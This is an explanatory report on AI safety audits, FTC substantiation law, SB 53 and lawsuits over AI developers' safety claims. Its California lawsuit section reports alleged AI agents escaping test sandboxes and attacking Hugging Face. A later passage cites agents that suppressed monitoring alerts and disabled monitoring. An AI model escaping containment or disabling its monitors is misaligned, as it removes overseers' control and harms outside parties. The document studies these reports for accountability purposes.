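| 3, high | Years. Auditors have full access to models and to internal messages about safety | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
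| 4, very high | Continuous. Several teams make unannounced inspections and use tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 was very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

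The meaning of a sentence like "Auditors found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability" depends heavily on the level of the audit. At level 1, the auditors largely trust what the company tells them. At level 2, they rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Probably only a level 2 audit would reveal that the company had reported its five best results out of ten.

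### The White House Accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy leading models should have internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

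The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
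| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make some of the promises easy to check. If a company hasn't named an auditor by January, reporters can ask whether it has hired one. The last commitment is weaker, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes that wording from the White House.

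None of the five commitments specifies what the auditor may see or requires the company to publish the findings. As Stan notes, they also set no deadline for finishing the audit. A level 2 audit takes months, so an auditor hired on 31 December couldn't complete one before the board meeting planned for January. The company could therefore truthfully tell customers in February that it has an external safety auditor, even if the auditor has reached no conclusion about its models.

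## What evidence does the law require behind an advertised safety property?

US law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before it advertises the claim. The evidence required depends partly on how much harm a false claim could do. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if the chatbot is safe.

### What makes a claim deceptive

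Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to mislead people. The FTC doesn't have to show that it actually misled anyone.
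- It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

A seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, is liable for the false one. The seller isn't liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Accurate small print may not be enough to correct a false headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline. A company that advertises a "completely safe" model therefore can't rely on a caveat 150 pages into its system card.

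### Express claims, implied claims and puffery

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on what its advertisement tells people, directly or indirectly. These examples are invented:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Express | "Tests prove that our chatbot refuses 99% of requests for dangerous advice." | Tests that show this |
| Implied | "Four hundred schools trust our chatbot with their pupils." | Support for every reasonable reading, which probably includes "It is safe for children" |
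| Puffery | "The friendliest chatbot in the galaxy!" | None |

Puffery is praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and the FTC generally doesn't challenge it. But context can turn praise into a factual claim. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because, alongside the company's other exaggerations, the phrase made the antenna's claimed superiority more believable. "World-class safety" might have the same effect above a chart of refusal rates.

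"Aligned" could fall into any of these categories. "AI aligned with human flourishing" may be too vague to count as a factual claim. "More aligned than our competitors' models" is a comparison, and the FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* applies the same standard to comparisons as to other advertising. An opinion introduced with "we believe" can still be deceptive if the company doesn't honestly hold it, misstates the basis for it, or words it so that people reasonably take it as fact.

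### The reasonable basis requirement

In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) explained why an unsupported claim can be deceptive even if it is true. An objective claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it, and consumers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the seller had none. The rule goes back to a case about Pfizer's advertised claim that one of its products would anaesthetise nerves in sunburned skin. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, quotes the FTC's warning that a claim without a reasonable basis is illegal "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true".

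A company can't make up for missing evidence by running its first proper test after the advertisement appears. The FTC may still consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, or how strict an order should be. If later tests prove the claim true, the FTC will often not bring a case.

An advertisement that mentions a particular kind of evidence, as "tests prove" does, commits the company to having that evidence. Otherwise the FTC weighs six factors from the Pfizer case. Suppose a company sells schools a homework chatbot with a filter that "blocks all harmful outputs":

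| Factor | How it applies to the filter |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | The claim is absolute, concerns children's safety and is hard for a teacher to check |
| Product | Pupils use the chatbot alone, and it can produce endless different replies |
| Consequences of a false claim | A pupil could get instructions for self-harm, and a school that trusts the filter may supervise less |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | Schools could choose a filter that protects their pupils |
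| Cost of getting evidence | Checking 3,000 replies at two minutes each takes 100 hours |
| What experts consider reasonable | Probably realistic conversations, attacks designed to beat this filter, and people checking any automated judge |

Most of these factors favor requiring a lot of evidence. The benefits of a truthful claim can favor a less strict standard, because a strict one may keep useful information from buyers. *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives the example of health claims for cereals, where a mistake would have done little harm and the information was very valuable. This argument is weaker for the school filter, since a mistake could get a child hurt.

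Even 3,000 replies without a failure would support only a claim of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" failures under the rule of three, so the company has to change its claim. It could advertise that version 4 of the filter blocked 2,991 of 3,000 harmful replies in a stated test, and publish its definition of "harmful".

The FTC usually requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health and safety claims, according to a paper from the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011). The FTC's recent orders against sellers of AI products use similar phrases, often without "scientific". The three orders below came from settlements, so nobody ruled on whether the FTC's allegations were true.

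### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies sells Express, a walk-through scanner for schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC's announcement of its case against the company, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items, without making people empty their pockets. It also claimed that schools would spend 70% less on labour than with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

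The FTC alleged that Express had missed weapons in schools while setting off alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 it reportedly missed a seven-inch knife later used to stab a student. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the students without weapons set off the alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 people every morning.

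A scanner set to catch more knives also flags more laptops, but Evolv's advertising promised that its scanners would catch knives and ignore laptops. Sellers of AI safeguards can make the same mistake by quoting the share of attacks blocked at a strict setting alongside the share of harmless requests answered at a lenient one. Buyers should ask for both figures at the setting they will use.

Evolv also advertised testing by a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. The complaint alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. These details come from *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), which supported the case. Ferguson was then one of the FTC's five commissioners and later became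 its chairman.

A federal magistrate judge signed the agreed order on 5 December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) records that Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order forbids Evolv to make claims about matters such as detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate.

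The evidence must also be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". A company under such an order can't run ten tests, advertise the best result and ignore the other nine.

Evolv paid no penalty, but it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no authority to create a right to cancel. Ferguson thought the FTC had this authority, but only just.

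Evolv's interim chief executive told Government Technology that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". In its complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called the difference between "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction". The settlement doesn't show who was right. A scanner could work fairly well and still fall far short of its advertising. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv's scanners found five knives in a school district in Rockford, Illinois, but repeatedly gave false alarms for harmless devices such as laptops.

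### Workado's AI detector

Workado sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the complaint alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing content. Testing found about 53% accuracy on non-academic text.

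Whether the detector "did no better than a coin toss", as an FTC official said, depends on what the 53% measures. The FTC's press release describes it as the accuracy on general-purpose content, which would support the comparison if half of the texts were human. The analysis describes it as the accuracy on "non-academic AI-generated text". If so, the detector missed 47% of AI-written texts but may have made few mistakes about human ones. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would be right 76% of the time on an equal mixture, which is much better than a coin toss but far below 98%.

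The FTC proposed an order against Workado in April 2025 and later approved it by three votes to none. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required Workado to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

Under the proposed order, the evidence has to be sufficient in "timeliness" as well as quantity and quality. Timeliness would matter a lot for alignment claims because companies update their models often.

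### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", that it had been trained on "millions of faces", and that nobody could fool it with a photo or video. In presentations to business customers, IntelliVision said that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

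IntelliVision had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that tests face recognition and publishes the results. The software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and it wasn't among the 100 best algorithms at recognising two images of the same person. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to make multiple variants of those images.

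The complaint calls the accuracy and training claims "false or misleading", since the FTC thought it could show they were wrong. For the claims about bias and photos, it adds the alternative that IntelliVision lacked evidence when it made them. The FTC could therefore have won on the photo claim without finding a photo that fooled the system.

Ferguson (2024) said in another concurring statement that the FTC was not choosing between possible definitions of "bias". One definition is unequal error rates, while others consider the developer's intentions or how carefully it trained the system. IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in Ferguson's view the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal error rates.

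By the same reasoning, a company that advertises an "aligned" assistant without saying what it means might need evidence that the assistant follows instructions, doesn't deceive users and doesn't pursue goals of its own. Defining the word would be much easier than gathering all that evidence. However, if "aligned" is so vague that reasonable customers take it as praise, the company may need no evidence at all. The FTC hasn't settled when an alignment claim is specific enough to need evidence.

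The FTC's final order, approved unanimously, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, lack of bias or resistance to being fooled by photos and videos unless competent and reliable testing supports them.

### Fewer cases about tools, more about claims

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce customer reviews. The FTC argued that users could deceive people with these reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the service.

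In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and consider changing any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set aside the Rytr order that December. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explained that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr made deceptive marketing material, or even that anyone had published a false review made with the tool. It also quoted Ferguson's earlier objection that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and paper.

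This change doesn't weaken the rule on substantiation, because the Rytr case was not about Rytr's own claims. In the same document, the FTC promised to keep acting against people who deceive consumers about what their AI can do. However, the change may encourage companies to say nothing about safety. If the FTC is reluctant to sue over what a model might help people do, a company that makes no safety claims has less to fear than one that makes a specific claim.

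The FTC has continued to bring cases about false claims, with more than a dozen started in 2025 by Fleischaker's count (2026, *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*). Many involved claims made to other businesses, and the same standards apply to those claims. This matters for alignment claims because the customer for an AI agent is often a bank or a hospital. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for other companies to use.

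*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several recent cases. Three companies sold "Active Listening", a service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the companies were just reselling email lists at a markup. The proposed orders would require them to pay a total of $930,000. The FTC also accused Air AI of making unsupported promises about earnings and performance to small businesses, and the company faces an $18 million judgment under a proposed order.

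### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about companies that deliberately steer their models away from accurate answers. An executive order had directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs". The proposal cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that might lead companies to steer their models this way.

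The argument is that AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best answers the technology allows, so consumers reasonably expect accuracy to be the goal. A company that secretly trains its system to prioritize another objective may therefore be deceiving consumers, even if it is trying to obey a state law. DiResta explains that a wrong answer is not deceptive by itself. A company can avoid the problem by disclosing its objectives, but not if it buries the disclosure in its terms of service.

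Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the FTC didn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The objection about consumers is weak, because the law requires only that a claim be *likely* to mislead. The objection about advertisements is stronger, because the FTC still has to show a material misrepresentation or omission, as Free Press (2026), a media policy group, points out. A company that calls its chatbot "helpful" may not have promised that accuracy comes before everything else. The FTC could survey consumers to find out how they understand such words.

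Fentonmiller also complains that the proposal ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech, including one that gave video games full constitutional protection. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". A coalition led by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

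The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. This seems partly right, since developers train every chat model to prefer some replies over others, so there is no unsteered version to use as a baseline. But some steering is clearly deceptive. A company that secretly trained a medical chatbot to recommend a sponsor's drug over a better one couldn't defend itself by saying that all models are steered.

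The proposal could affect alignment work, which often involves training a model not to give people what they ask for. Most users probably expect a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, even though an accurate answer exists, but they may not expect it to exaggerate the risks of a legal drug to discourage them from taking it. A company that trained its chatbot to exaggerate in this way would have good reason to say so clearly.

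The statement was still a proposal when DiResta described it on 19 August 2026, nearly three weeks after the comment period ended. The Federal Register entry gives no effective date. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

### How far the standard carries over to alignment

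Two parts of the legal standard are useful for judging alignment claims. First, the company must have evidence for its claim, so a customer can reject the claim that a model is safe without proving that it is dangerous. Second, the evidence must be stronger when the stakes are higher. Calling an agent that controls a power station "safe" requires far more support than saying the same of a chatbot that recommends films.

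The standard is harder to apply when nobody agrees on how to measure the property. Evolv's scanners either detected a knife or didn't, and a tester can check Workado's answers on texts whose authors are known. IntelliVision's software had already been through a government test. There is no comparable test for "Our trading agent has no hidden goals," and models that recognise when they are being tested make it harder to design one. A company under an order like Evolv's would struggle to find a method that the profession "generally accepts".

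The lack of a good test is a bad reason to accept a claim without strong evidence, though a company might argue that experts can't reasonably expect more. The company can always make a narrower claim, such as "Auditors who found eight of ten planted objectives in other models found none in this one." If even that evidence is too expensive to get, the company can leave the claim out.

The lack of an FTC challenge doesn't show that a claim is well supported. The FTC's 1984 statement says that it will rarely publicise substantiation investigations before they are complete. Enforcement can also be slow. IntelliVision began making some of its claims in late 2018, and the FTC announced its case in December 2024. A buyer can ask much sooner what evidence the company had on the day it made the claim, which is the most important question.

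Other laws may apply to the same claim. Texas reached its agreement with Pieces Technologies under state law, and investors misled by a company have their own legal remedies. A grant proposal isn't usually an advertisement, so funders can use the FTC's standard but shouldn't rely on the FTC to enforce it.

### The UK and the EU

British and European rules also put the burden of proof on the advertiser. The UK's advertising code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can rule a claim misleading if the advertiser lacks adequate evidence. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and regulators can require a trader to prove a factual claim and treat it as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate. The directive does allow puffery, meaning exaggerated statements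 that people aren't meant to take literally.

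## Can AI developers be held to their public statements about safety?

AI developers can be liable under consumer protection law, California's AI safety law and securities law for what they tell the public about safety. Statements about a company's own conduct, such as "We monitor every test", are the easiest to enforce because the company's records should show whether they were true. Statements about what a model is inclined to do are much harder to disprove in court.

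### What California says OpenAI promised

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. That July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly. It had also said that it tested them in sandboxes, isolated environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage. The state calls these assurances misleading.

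The assurance about sandboxes is easier to challenge, since a single escape shows the sandbox wasn't strong enough. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

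The dates of the 80 incidents matter more than the failure rate, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. If OpenAI had already recorded twenty escapes when it described its sandboxes as secure, the description was misleading from the start. If all the escapes came later, the state would have to argue that OpenAI should have corrected the description. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. These are different failings, because OpenAI could only have ignored signs it knew about.

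The dispute over monitoring depends more on wording. *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but didn't monitor the models' reasoning live in the relevant environments. OpenAI could reply that recording everything an agent does and reviewing the records later is also continuous monitoring. The state's strongest evidence is OpenAI's own account that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This shows that the monitoring failed, but it doesn't show that there was none, which is what would make OpenAI's promise a lie.

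The state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its document on managing severe risks. A court would have to decide whether readers would think that passage described what OpenAI was already doing or what it planned to do.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. That disclosure is misleading only if OpenAI implied that there were no others, and the two counts may use different definitions, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that the company hid the other two-thirds.

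OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets. These statements probably don't contradict each other, since each company may have been talking only about its own customers. But someone who read only OpenAI's statement could have wrongly concluded that no customer data was affected at either company.

### The legal grounds and OpenAI's response

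California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent under this law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the public shares, such as the safe use of computer systems. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. A court could find the testing dangerous and the assurances accurate, so a win for California wouldn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had misled anyone.

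California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $400,000 if it counted 80 violations by each defendant, but $500 million if it counted one violation by each defendant for each of 100,000 people who had read a misleading assurance. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, partly under the same law, counting misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants as separate violations.

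Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

Pusateri may be right that the problem is widespread. Four organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that case, cites reports that several of the companies were investigating similar incidents. But this answers the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless better than the charge that it misdescribed its safeguards, because a lab has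 even less excuse for telling the public its sandboxes are secure if every lab struggles to contain its agents.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It subpoenaed the company's records in September and says it received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state wrote its complaint without most of the internal records that would show what OpenAI knew and when.

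None of this has been tested at trial. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and a press statement is not a legal defence. According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", but repeating the claim publicly adds no evidence for it.

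Officials can be careless with words too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office writes in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. California alleges that the models were still in testing. The difference matters because the dispute is about whether OpenAI contained models it had not released.

### Florida's case about families and users

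Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses them of ignoring internal and external safety warnings and putting children at great risk (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*). In its ten-count complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of marketing a product it knew was unsafe as reliable and child-friendly (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). The alleged harms include suicide, mass shootings and financial fraud.

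The statements in Florida's case more clearly matter to customers. A parent might let a child use ChatGPT because OpenAI calls it child-friendly, but few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer isolates experimental models. But "child-friendly" is vaguer than "We monitor our tests continuously," and OpenAI might argue that it is puffery.

Internal warnings could help Florida with this problem. Suppose a company's safety team had written "This is not safe for under-13s" a month before the company advertised the product as child-friendly. A court wouldn't need an exact definition of "child-friendly" to see the conflict.

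Florida also has to address causation, since a chatbot may have encouraged someone who later died without causing their death. Even if the state can't prove causation, it could still show that the marketing was deceptive, because that requires different evidence.

By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT. Boone reports that OpenAI responded to these lawsuits in October by pointing to ChatGPT's existing protections for children and promising further improvements. The marketing could still have been inaccurate, since a product can have safety features and be unsuitable for a ten-year-old.

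### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was written to address AI developers' public statements about safety. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

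SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, and they may not make such statements about whether they follow it.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The claim "Our chatbot is safe for children" would normally fall outside the ban. "We can stop our agents from escaping" could fall inside it because the statement is about managing the risk, even if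 no escape has come close to causing $1 billion in damage.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a safety director might write "We monitor all our agents" because a dashboard shows every server in green. If an engineer had warned her the week before that the dashboard missed a third of the servers, her statement may have been sincere but not reasonable. If nobody had reason to doubt the dashboard, the exception would probably protect the company.

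Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only against large developers. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The publicity and the order to hand over records might worry such a company more than the fine.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, did not mention the tiers.

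OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. That is a serious gap if the newer framework promises one. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately without publishing them, so the accusation depends partly on whether the newer framework promises to publish tiers or only to assign them.

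In the same example, if OpenAI had broken its framework, its public confidence that it had complied could also violate the ban on false statements, unless that confidence was sincere and reasonable. A company that had asked its lawyers to compare the framework with its practices would be in a much better position than one that had just assumed it was complying.

The Midas Project can accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53 but can't sue for penalties under it. The cover of California's November complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still come up, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws.

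### Statements to investors

Investors can also hold a company to what it says. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, bans false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares and other securities. It also bans half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. Investors who sue must prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

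Facts about safety can be material to investors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, charged BP with misleading investors about how fast oil was leaking from its well after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle the charges. An AI developer's investors might likewise care about containment, because an escaped agent can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a pause in training.

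Companies sometimes try to avoid liability by presenting a fact as an opinion. The US Supreme Court limited this tactic in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were legal. An honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, investors would probably expect a company that says "We believe our agents are safe to deploy" to have tested the agents.

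Forecasts get more protection. Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and included meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. "We expect our next model to be more honest" could qualify, but "Our current model is honest" couldn't, because it describes the present. The law doesn't stop the SEC from suing.

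A warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. For example, a developer might say that its agents "could" escape from a test environment when it knows that several already have. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on similar grounds. Alphabet had told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed, although it had allegedly discovered a serious privacy flaw in its social network.

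### Why a public offering raises the stakes

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the document contains a material misstatement, buyers can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, unless they show they investigated properly. The 1995 protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, although courts may still excuse a forecast that came with clear and specific warnings.

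The sums can be far larger than the penalties in SB 53. In a hypothetical case, a developer sells 100 million shares at $50 each and states in its registration statement that it monitors all its agents continuously. Newspapers reveal that it monitored only half of them, and the price falls to $40. The buyers could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion, which is a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company would owe less if it could show that something else caused part of the fall.

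Liability for false statements in a registration statement gives lawyers, directors and banks a strong reason to check every factual sentence about safety. Blog posts rarely get that scrutiny. Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, so it now faces this liability. A reader can use a registration statement to check a developer's other claims. If a company advertises that its models "won't deceive you" but tells investors that it can't reliably detect deception, the statement to investors is probably the better guide to what the company can support.

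### Four companies that exaggerated their AI

US authorities have already applied securities law to misleading claims about the use of AI, known as AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system that predicted which companies would succeed, but according to the SEC it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

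Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech technology in its early units. Presto had also claimed that its own later version eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition.

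Nate was a shopping app that supposedly used AI to buy things from any website. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that the app worked without human intervention, when its automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. Nate's shares weren't publicly traded, so a start-up's pitch to private investors can also be prosecuted as securities fraud.

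None of these cases was about safety, and the truth in each was unusually easy to establish. Delphia either had built the system or hadn't, and people were entering Nate's orders by hand. A safety claim such as "We test every model for sabotage before our staff use it" is similar, because a company either ran the tests or didn't.

### Does liability make companies careful or quiet?

Supporters of liability argue that companies will check their safety claims if false ones are expensive. Critics worry that companies will just say less. Both can be right. Suppose a developer wants to announce, "We monitor all our agents continuously." The announcement would bring in $2 million of business, but there is a 10% chance that it is false, in which case it would cost the company $50 million. The expected cost of $5 million exceeds the $2 million gain, so the company has a reason to check the claim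 first, but also a reason to say nothing.

| Choice | Expected result if checking costs $1 million | Expected result if checking costs $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Announce without checking | −$3 million | −$3 million |
| Check, then announce only if true | +$0.8 million | −$1.2 million |
| Say nothing | $0 | $0 |

A company that is liable for its public statements about safety will check them when that is easy and say nothing when it is hard. Without liability, it would make the statements unchecked either way. Claims about a model's goals are among the hardest to check, so we should expect careful companies to drop them first.

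Research on securities lawsuits provides some evidence for the critics' view. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies involved in 827 shareholder lawsuits over disclosure and found that they gave investors less information afterwards, with no sign that its quality had improved. Financial forecasts differ from safety reports, but both are often voluntary, and a company can avoid being wrong in either by not publishing it.

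OpenAI's experience could discourage other developers from looking for safety problems, because Bonta would have had less to quote from a company that had never looked. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites the company's research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

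But silence didn't protect OpenAI either. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from what it told investigators, and the state now uses the gap between 80 and 27 as evidence of poor transparency. A company that says little also gives up the chance to explain an incident before a regulator does.

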